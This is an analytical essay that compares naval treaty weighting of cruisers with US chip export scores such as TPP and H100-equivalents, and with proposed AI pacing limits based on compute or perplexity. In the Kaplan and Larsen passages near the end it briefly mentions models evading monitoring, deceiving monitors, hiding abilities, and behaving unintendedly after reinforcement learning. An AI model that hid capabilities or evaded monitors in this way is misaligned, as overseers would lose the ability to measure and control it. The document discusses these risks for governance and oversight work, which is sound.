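The treaty used calibre to separate powerful cruisers from weaker ones. Inspectors could check calibre easily, and in 1930 it usually matched the size of the ship. But a 6-inch cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons, as Naval Gazing (2019) points out, and could carry any number of guns.

Japan had used up its allowance of 8-inch cruisers, so in 1931 it began the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five turrets. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but they were considerably heavier. The United States followed with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns on about 10,000 tons. The ten Omahas left 73,000 tons of the American allowance for new 6-inch cruisers. The Navy could have built ten ships of 7,000 tons, the size the Board had suggested in 1929, but it built seven Brooklyns.

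This was a change of mind for many American officers. In 1930 Rear Admiral Day of the General Board had seen no advantage in a 6-inch cruiser of 9,000 or 10,000 tons. Pratt, whose view was closer to what happened, told the senators that the treaty did not reduce the size of a single ship and that he had never agreed to a 7,000-ton cruiser. Once the treaty had fixed the number of 8-inch cruisers, a large ship with 6-inch guns became the most powerful cruiser a navy could still add.

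With fifteen 6-inch guns, a cruiser on the weaker side of the line could match an 8-inch cruiser at close range, though probably not at long range. By the figures Rear Admiral Leahy gave the Senate for guns in turrets, the fifteen guns would fire 9,450 pounds of shell a minute, slightly more than the 9,360 pounds from the nine guns of a new 8-inch cruiser. At 12,000 yards, by Rear Admiral Robison's estimate of the rates of fire, the 6-inch ship would deliver only about two thirds as much as the 8-inch one.

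Two later ships show that a cruiser's gun calibre revealed little about the rest of the ship. The *Wichita*, the last of the eighteen American 8-inch cruisers, used a modified Brooklyn design with nine 8-inch guns instead of fifteen 6-inch ones. The two designs were about the same size and had much the same hull, but the treaty put them in different sub-categories. The *Mogami* changed type after the treaty limits had expired, when Japan replaced the 6.1-inch turrets on all four ships of the class with 8-inch ones.

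The United States, Britain and France tried to close the gap in the 1936 treaty, which Japan did not sign. They agreed to lay down no more 8-inch cruisers until 1943 and to limit new 6-inch cruisers to 8,000 tons each.

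## How do today's rules weight computer chips by performance?

The naval powers gave up weighting cruiser tonnage in 1930, but the United States has long used a similar method to decide which computers need an export licence. It currently scores a chip by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second by the length of the numbers it works on. Researchers also convert mixed stocks of AI chips into an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. Both are performance-weighted compute metrics, which adjust a raw count of chips or operations for how much useful work they do.

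### Two earlier export scores

For more than a decade, US officials scored computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes US export rules, gives both this formula and its replacement in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

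The calculation had three steps. The first was to find each processor's rate of operations, R. The second was to multiply R by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits (binary digits) in each number:

L = 1/3 + word length/96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The third step added the processors together, with a discount on every one after the first, whereas the American cruiser formulas of 1929 added up the ships without a discount. If the processors shared memory, each extra one usually counted for 75 per cent, so two processors scoring 1,000 apiece had a combined score of 1,750. If they did not, the discount depended on the number of processors and the speed of the links between them.

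By 2006, CTP was overrating cheap, ordinary processors. These had gained multimedia features that performed many short operations, and counting those operations could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also did too little to distinguish large groups of ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. American officials worried more about vector computers because of their military uses.

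The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counted only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is again each processor's rate, now in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. For most destinations, a computer needed a licence if it scored more than 0.75. A vector machine performing one trillion operations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence. An ordinary machine scored only 0.3 at that speed and could perform up to 2.5 trillion operations per second without exceeding the limit.

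These weights rested on better evidence than Jones's gun factor, because officials could run the same test programs on both kinds of computer, but the bureau still called the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation". The agencies had also decided which machines they wanted to control before they settled on the formula, and they set the limit high enough to exempt ordinary clusters of the kind China could already build.

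Officials had considered other measures since 1999, including a count of processors and formulas that accounted for the speed of memory or of the links between processors. They rejected them all because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to disclose more confidential data. Memory speed became a problem again nearly twenty years later.

### Total processing performance

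APP was a poor guide to AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which APP does not count, but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones.

In October 2022 the bureau created a separate entry for advanced chips in its control list, numbered 3A090, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes. A year later it rewrote the entry in a rule published as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The score in the revised entry is total processing performance (TPP):

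TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. For most chips, TPP is therefore the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for data containing many zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary speed.

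TPP multiplies by bit length because a chip can often perform twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Its TPP is then the same at either length. The table compares the weight each score gives a single operation, leaving out APP's weight for processor type.

| Bits per number | CTP | APP | TPP, relative to 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
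| 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 |

TPP mainly measures the short operations that officials removed in 2006 because they inflated the score used at the time. The weights changed because officials had changed their minds about which uses of computers were dangerous.

If the rule limited only TPP per chip, a buyer could avoid it by ordering more chips that were each a little weaker. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Cutting an A100 in half would halve both its TPP and its area, leaving its density unchanged.

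A chip falls under the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the same two-part test. A second part, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips in two bands:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
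- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

### The A100, the H100 and the H20

Nvidia's specifications give these scores for three of its chips. The A100 is the version with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the H100 is the main data-centre version.

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (the row above × 16) | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
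| Silicon area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The A100 is only 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800 and slightly above the density limit of 5.92, so the bureau probably chose both numbers with this chip in mind.

The 2022 version of the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 had the same processing score as the A100, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. In 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 under the rule.

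Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, as specially designed to meet the US limits. The H20 stays out of the first band of 3A090.b because its TPP is 32 points below the minimum, and out of the second because its density is 2.9, below the minimum of 3.2. A chip of the same size that was 1.4 per cent faster would have come under control. The H20's large area also helped, since the same processing power on a much smaller piece of silicon would have put it in the second band.

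### Why a low-scoring chip ran models well

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, much as the naval formulas left out armour and range.

Bandwidth matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read it at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48 times, so a single user would get text faster from the H20.

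The H20 has processing power to spare in this example. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens. To use the spare power, companies serve many users at once, so that each pass through the parameters produces one token for every user. The table gives the most tokens per second each chip could produce for all its users combined.

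| Users served together | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 1,829 | 1,531 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2,114 | 4,786 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 2,114 | 14,136 | 0.15 |

The H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 users, and the H100 at about 295. Above about 295 users, the ratio between the two chips' performance is the same as the ratio between their TPP scores.

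This simplified calculation leaves out the memory that a chip has to read for each user's conversation. Including it would favour the H20, especially in long conversations. The calculation also assumes that the whole model runs on one chip, while companies usually spread large models over several. But it shows how the H20 could be better than an H100 or much worse, depending on how its owner used it. Similarly, the value of a 6-inch gun depended on range.

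Training a model from scratch is closer to the bottom row, because the chip processes large amounts of text at once. An H100 could be nearly seven times as fast as an H20 for that work. But training and use overlap, since developers also train models by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones. The H20 does well at writing the answers.

Public comparisons of chips often leave out bandwidth too. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. The H200, a later version of the H100 with faster memory, has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

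### Adding memory bandwidth to the rules

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) first restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that manufacturers place next to the processor in an AI chip. These controls, which were separate from those on processors, made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips but did not change the H20's score.

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly, without changing the TPP formula. Three months later, Becher recounts, the Trump administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

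The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced a numerical limit on bandwidth. The bureau previously normally refused licences for controlled chips going to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

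The bureau gave the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and the MI325X has 20,800 and 6,000. The MI325X's TPP is so close to the limit that the bureau may have set the limit to include that chip.

The rule therefore added a bandwidth limit to the regulations but allowed more bandwidth than before. The limit is more than 60 per cent above the bandwidth of the H20, the chip that prompted the restrictions nine months earlier.

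The bureau set separate limits for TPP and bandwidth, so it did not have to decide how much processing a given amount of bandwidth was worth. A controlled chip with a bandwidth of 7,000 gigabytes a second or a TPP of 22,000 fails the test, however low its other figure is. The London treaty had avoided a similar problem by giving 8-inch and 6-inch cruisers separate limits.

The rule defines bandwidth carefully, perhaps because officials had found such terms hard to define before 2006. The definition covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot avoid the limit just by moving the memory. It excludes only memory that the chip reaches through its links to other equipment, and only if the applicant already counts that traffic as link speed. This exception may leave a gap, because applicants must report link speed but the rule does not limit it.

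An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. An exporter can send China no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. In the introduction to the rule, this limit is half the quantity of the product, while in the regulation it is half the aggregate TPP, the sum of all the chips' scores. For a single model of chip, the two limits are the same.

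In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to a limit on processing alone. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked buildings.

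The limit equals about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s. The A100s would have roughly a third more total memory bandwidth, so they might be better at running some models, but they count the same. The bureau wants to restrict computing power for both training and running advanced models, and TPP is a much better measure for training than for running them. H20s may not count at all, because the rule covers chips in entry 3A090 and the H20's scores put it outside that entry.

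The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The same chip can therefore count in full or not at all depending on its use, which a data sheet doesn't show.

In December 2026 the main tests are as follows:

| Question | Measure | Does memory bandwidth count? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in entry 3A090? | TPP and performance density | No |
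| Will the bureau consider a licence for China case by case? | TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Yes |
| How much of the product can go to China? | At most half the aggregate TPP shipped to US customers | No |
| Does a foreign data centre serving Chinese companies need licensed chips? | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | No |

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

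Export officials mostly score one chip at a time, while researchers want to know how much computing power a company or country has in total. Research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips and data centres, report this in H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips expressed as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. The usual calculation is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip / speed of an H100)

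The H100 is the unit of comparison, as the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser was in Stimson's plan. At 16 bits, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and an H100 performs 989.5 trillion, so 1,000 A100s count as about 315 H100-equivalents. The total for a mix of chips is the sum of their H100-equivalents.

The result depends on how the researcher defines speed. In the next table, the first column of figures uses 16-bit operations. The second uses each chip's fastest 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point format, or 16-bit if the chip supports neither. Floating-point numbers, the usual kind in AI training, can represent both very large and very small values. The third column uses memory bandwidth. The B200 is a more recent Nvidia chip.

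| One chip, in H100-equivalents | 16-bit operations | Shortest floating-point format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 4.55 | 2.39 |

The A100's value halves in the second column because it has no 8-bit floating-point format and must work at 16 bits, while the H100 doubles its speed by using 8. The B200's value doubles because it can use 4-bit numbers and the H100 cannot. How fair the larger figure is depends on how well a model still works with such short numbers, which varies by model and task.

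A stock of 100,000 H20s counts as either about 15,000 H100-equivalents or 119,000, depending on the column used. The choice of column could therefore considerably change estimates of China's total computing power if H20s make up much of it. A careful researcher might use the first figure for training and something closer to the second for running models.

All these conversions use peak speeds, which chips rarely reach in practice. They also add chips together without adjusting for how well they are connected, although 10,000 chips in one well-connected data centre can train a large model much faster than the same chips spread over fifty sites. CTP made some allowance for this.

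### Weights without a rival's consent

The United States set some of these weights jointly with other countries. The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed on the APP formula in December 2005. China, whose computers had influenced the limit, was not a member.

The United States wrote the TPP rules itself, so it can change a limit quickly, as it did in January 2026, without consulting China. Nor did it need China's agreement to count a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one. Companies can object in comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise them to comment on the 12,000,000 limit and on how the bureau adds up linked data centres. However, the rule is already in force, and the bureau will make the decision.

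China can still decide whether to buy the chips. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these must stay outside mainland China.

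Research groups have even more freedom than the bureau, since nobody has to obey an estimate in H100-equivalents. If a group publishes how many chips of each type it counted, a reader who disagrees with its choice of number format can redo the calculation with another.

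## Would a weighted unit of computing power meet the same difficulties in a treaty?

The United States can choose weights for its export rules without asking anyone, but countries or companies that want to limit AI together have to agree on what to count. Their choices so far range from arithmetic operations, the closest equivalent to unweighted tonnage, to measures of how well a model performs.

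### Operations, chips and effective compute

The simplest unit is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the standard method adds the operations used in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, to those used in post-training, when the developer improves it at particular tasks. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A model whose total passes a threshold gets extra scrutiny.

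Each operation has a weight of 1 in the total, although some contribute much more than others to what a model can do. The total often leaves out the computing power developers use to generate training data or teach one model to imitate another. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining might soon become outdated, because companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering.

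In December 2026, for example, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had accepted that threshold when it supported a Californian AI law, and some of the models below it had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

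A treaty could count chips instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 H100s one year, and 10²⁵ would take about 800. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count chips than to reconstruct what a company had done with them, but a count of chips also leaves out algorithms.

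Effective compute is an attempt to include them. It adjusts training computation upward for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = C × M

C is the number of operations the developer actually used. M is the number of operations that the algorithms of some reference year would have needed for the same result, divided by C. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the older algorithms would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ to match it, M is 3. M works like Jones's gun factor, except that it raises the count instead of lowering it.

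Somebody has to estimate M. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did so by placing models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. It found faster improvement than earlier studies had, though its results were broadly consistent with theirs. A common earlier estimate was that the operations needed for a given result halve about every eight months, which multiplies M by 2.8 each year. At that rate, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset a little over two years of progress, and at the newer, higher rate it would offset less.

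M also varies with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A treaty that applied the larger figure to both would overrate the small run by a factor of more than three. So even a well-measured M may be right for only one size of run, just as a gun factor was right for only one range.

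Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would avoid such weights by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making its models more capable. Nobody would then have to decide how many of one company's chips equal another's. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 per cent to 19 and uses more of its chips to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself, by a year. But 15 per cent of a large company's chips is more than 15 per cent of a small one's, and an auditor would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. The Americans would have faced a similar problem in 1929 if they had counted cruisers at less than their full tonnage for doing police work.

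### Perplexity as the measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed measuring the outcome of pretraining directly, using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Better algorithms improve this score, so nobody has to estimate M separately.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is

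L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and its perplexity is e to the power L. Lower is better for both. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of 2.0.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

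On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gave the idea a larger purpose in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they backed perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Hugh Gibson's speech of April 1929 gave just as few numbers, but he had none to show, whereas OpenAI had already published its own.

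### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not cover reinforcement learning.

The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

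| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three Claude models with nearly identical losses also scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but OpenAI's scores show little difference in their pretraining, so most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training.

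How much this weakens a limit is partly an empirical question. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued under a cap that held perplexity fixed.

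On this evidence, a perplexity limit might roughly halve the speed of progress, which could still be worth having. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result may be too optimistic for them, because OpenAI gained the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about a year, and at his rate that would take more than three. That year was unusual, though, because OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on a large scale for the first time.

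Kaplan next objected that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argued that a company could easily change its training in ways that made the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, and so gives it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it was.

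An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. They would let auditors read the training code and give any model that looks suspicious extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

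Kaplan also expected a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks on which a model practises) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The 1930 treaty had a similar side effect, because its limit on cruisers with 8-inch guns led Japan and the United States to build large cruisers with fifteen smaller guns each.

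He proposed tracking loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His proposal resembles the treaty's separate limits more than the yardstick, because nobody would have to decide how much evasion equals a point of capability. Larsen and colleagues also want other measures, but would support a perplexity limit on its own if a reasonable third party administered it.

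### Who would set the weights, and who could see them?

Davidmanheim and Ivanov do not mention the naval yardstick. The parallels with 1929 that follow are an interpretation, not part of the argument between OpenAI and its critics.

In 1929 only officers of the navies that the formula would limit knew enough to write it. AI developers are in much the same position today. OpenAI suggested a measure and published its own results on it, and Anthropic responded with its internal version of a different measure. Davidmanheim complained that people who propose a common rule, even in good faith, should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

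AI does have some outside experts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts for testing every company's models. Whoever chose the texts would in effect be choosing weights, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than news. That choice may matter less than it seems, since Ivanov's main result hardly changed when he tried code, web text and a mixture of other material. Outside experts are also not always fully independent. Google DeepMind, which would be subject to any limit, helped pay for the Epoch AI benchmark study.

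In 1929 the ships were mostly public knowledge, but the Americans kept the weighting factors secret. An AI treaty could make its weighting factors public and still face secrecy, because companies hide the figures to be weighted. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". McCandlish likewise acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in disclosing Anthropic's training computation, a figure most laboratories keep secret.

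The companies have not yet published enough for a comparison. As Faisal explains, each measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so a reader can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Effective compute would be even harder to disclose, because a company would have to reveal how much its private algorithms help. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies. A government might accept that for its own firms, but it would be much less willing to accept inspectors from a rival country, who could copy what they saw.

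### Could each side choose weights that suit its own stock?

Perplexity can favour one side because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.72, much closer to Pachocki's 0.70. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day of the proposal, and several people replied that it was easy to adjust for. They were right, because dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, but no such correction existed for the gun factor.

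A treaty on national stocks of chips would be more contentious. The table compares two invented stocks of Nvidia's B200 and H20 chips.

| Stock, in H100-equivalents | 16-bit operations | Shortest floating-point format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: 100,000 B200s | 227,000 | 455,000 | 239,000 |
| Country B: 300,000 H20s | 45,000 | 45,000 | 357,000 |

Country A has five or ten times as much computing power as Country B if the treaty counts operations, but only two thirds as much if it counts bandwidth. If both had to stay under the same limit, A would argue for counting bandwidth and B for counting operations, and each would have a reasonable technical case.

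The two companies have not followed this pattern closely. McCandlish expects the lower threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. OpenAI proposed a limit on pretraining just as its own pretraining had begun to improve quickly again. Both may have reasons they have not given, and neither has yet had to accept a binding number. Even in 1929, weights did not always favour the people who proposed them, since the General Board's age curve gave American ships higher values than Jones's did.

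### What can tests settle?

The biggest advantage for negotiators of an AI treaty would be the ability to run experiments. The two countries in the table could run the same models on both chips, with different numbers of users, and measure the output. In the summer of 1929 the Americans had no 8-inch cruiser of the new type in service, and nobody could stage a battle to find out what one was worth. Ivanov's fitted line accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in capability among his 19 models, while Jones had no comparable data for his 0.96.

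Tests would establish how fast a chip performs a given task, but the parties would still have to agree on which tasks to count. Separate limits like those of 1930 would help less here, because a company can switch a chip from serving customers to training a model without altering it, whereas an 8-inch cruiser remained one unless a shipyard changed its guns.

A model's ability is also much easier to test than its danger. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A laboratory might measure a loss of 0.69 precisely and still not know whether the model could deceive its monitors. The negotiators of 1929 at least knew what they feared a cruiser could do, though they disagreed about which cruiser could do it better.

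### How quickly would the weights date?

Naval technology changed slowly enough for a formula to stay roughly right for several years. Jones took 2 per cent a year off a cruiser's value, or 14 per cent over the seven years from 1929 to 1936. If the operations needed for a given AI result halve every eight months, M grows about 1,400-fold in seven years, or nearly fortyfold at half that pace. An old cruiser also counted for less each year, whereas better algorithms make the chips a country already owns more useful. A country could therefore stay within a fixed limit on chips while its real capacity grew enormously.

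Negotiators could write a falling limit into a treaty, but they would have to forecast how fast algorithms would improve. They could instead let a technical body revise M every few months, but that body would then set each country's allowance. Perplexity needs fewer revisions because it already reflects better pretraining, though at Ivanov's 6.9 points a year a fixed limit would still gradually loosen.

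A limit can also create what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang, in which progress is held back and then arrives all at once. Companies would go on finding better algorithms while the limit stopped them from training stronger models, and a company could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or it broke the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. The Mogami class was a small naval example. Japan rearmed its four cruisers with 8-inch guns after the treaty limits expired, but the work took years in shipyards.

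Larsen and colleagues would also restrict the buildup of unused algorithms. They think a perplexity limit could still be useful, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm of faster progress once the limit is lifted, and governments might lift it only gradually or never.

### A third party

The yardstick compared two fleets, and Japan's claim to a share of the 8-inch cruisers upset the comparison. A perplexity limit would set a ceiling for every developer rather than a ratio between them, so nobody would have to decide whether a third company should be allowed 60 or 70 per cent of OpenAI's ability. Japan's kind of claim would arise again only if a treaty gave each country a share of the world's chips, since countries that were behind would then have a reason to ask for a larger share.

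Developers outside an agreement can overtake those that stop at its ceiling. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. An agreement between these two companies would not bind Google or any developer in China, and Larsen and colleagues point out that rivals could use algorithms leaked from a company observing the limit.

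On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If some leading models need well under 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" Claude models, so the strongest might still have needed more.

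A treaty on computing power would have to deal with small projects outside it, because 800 H100s running for a year can perform 10²⁵ operations. The naval powers did not have this problem in 1930, since a country outside their treaty could not build a 10,000-ton cruiser with a few hundred workers and a leaked set of drawings.
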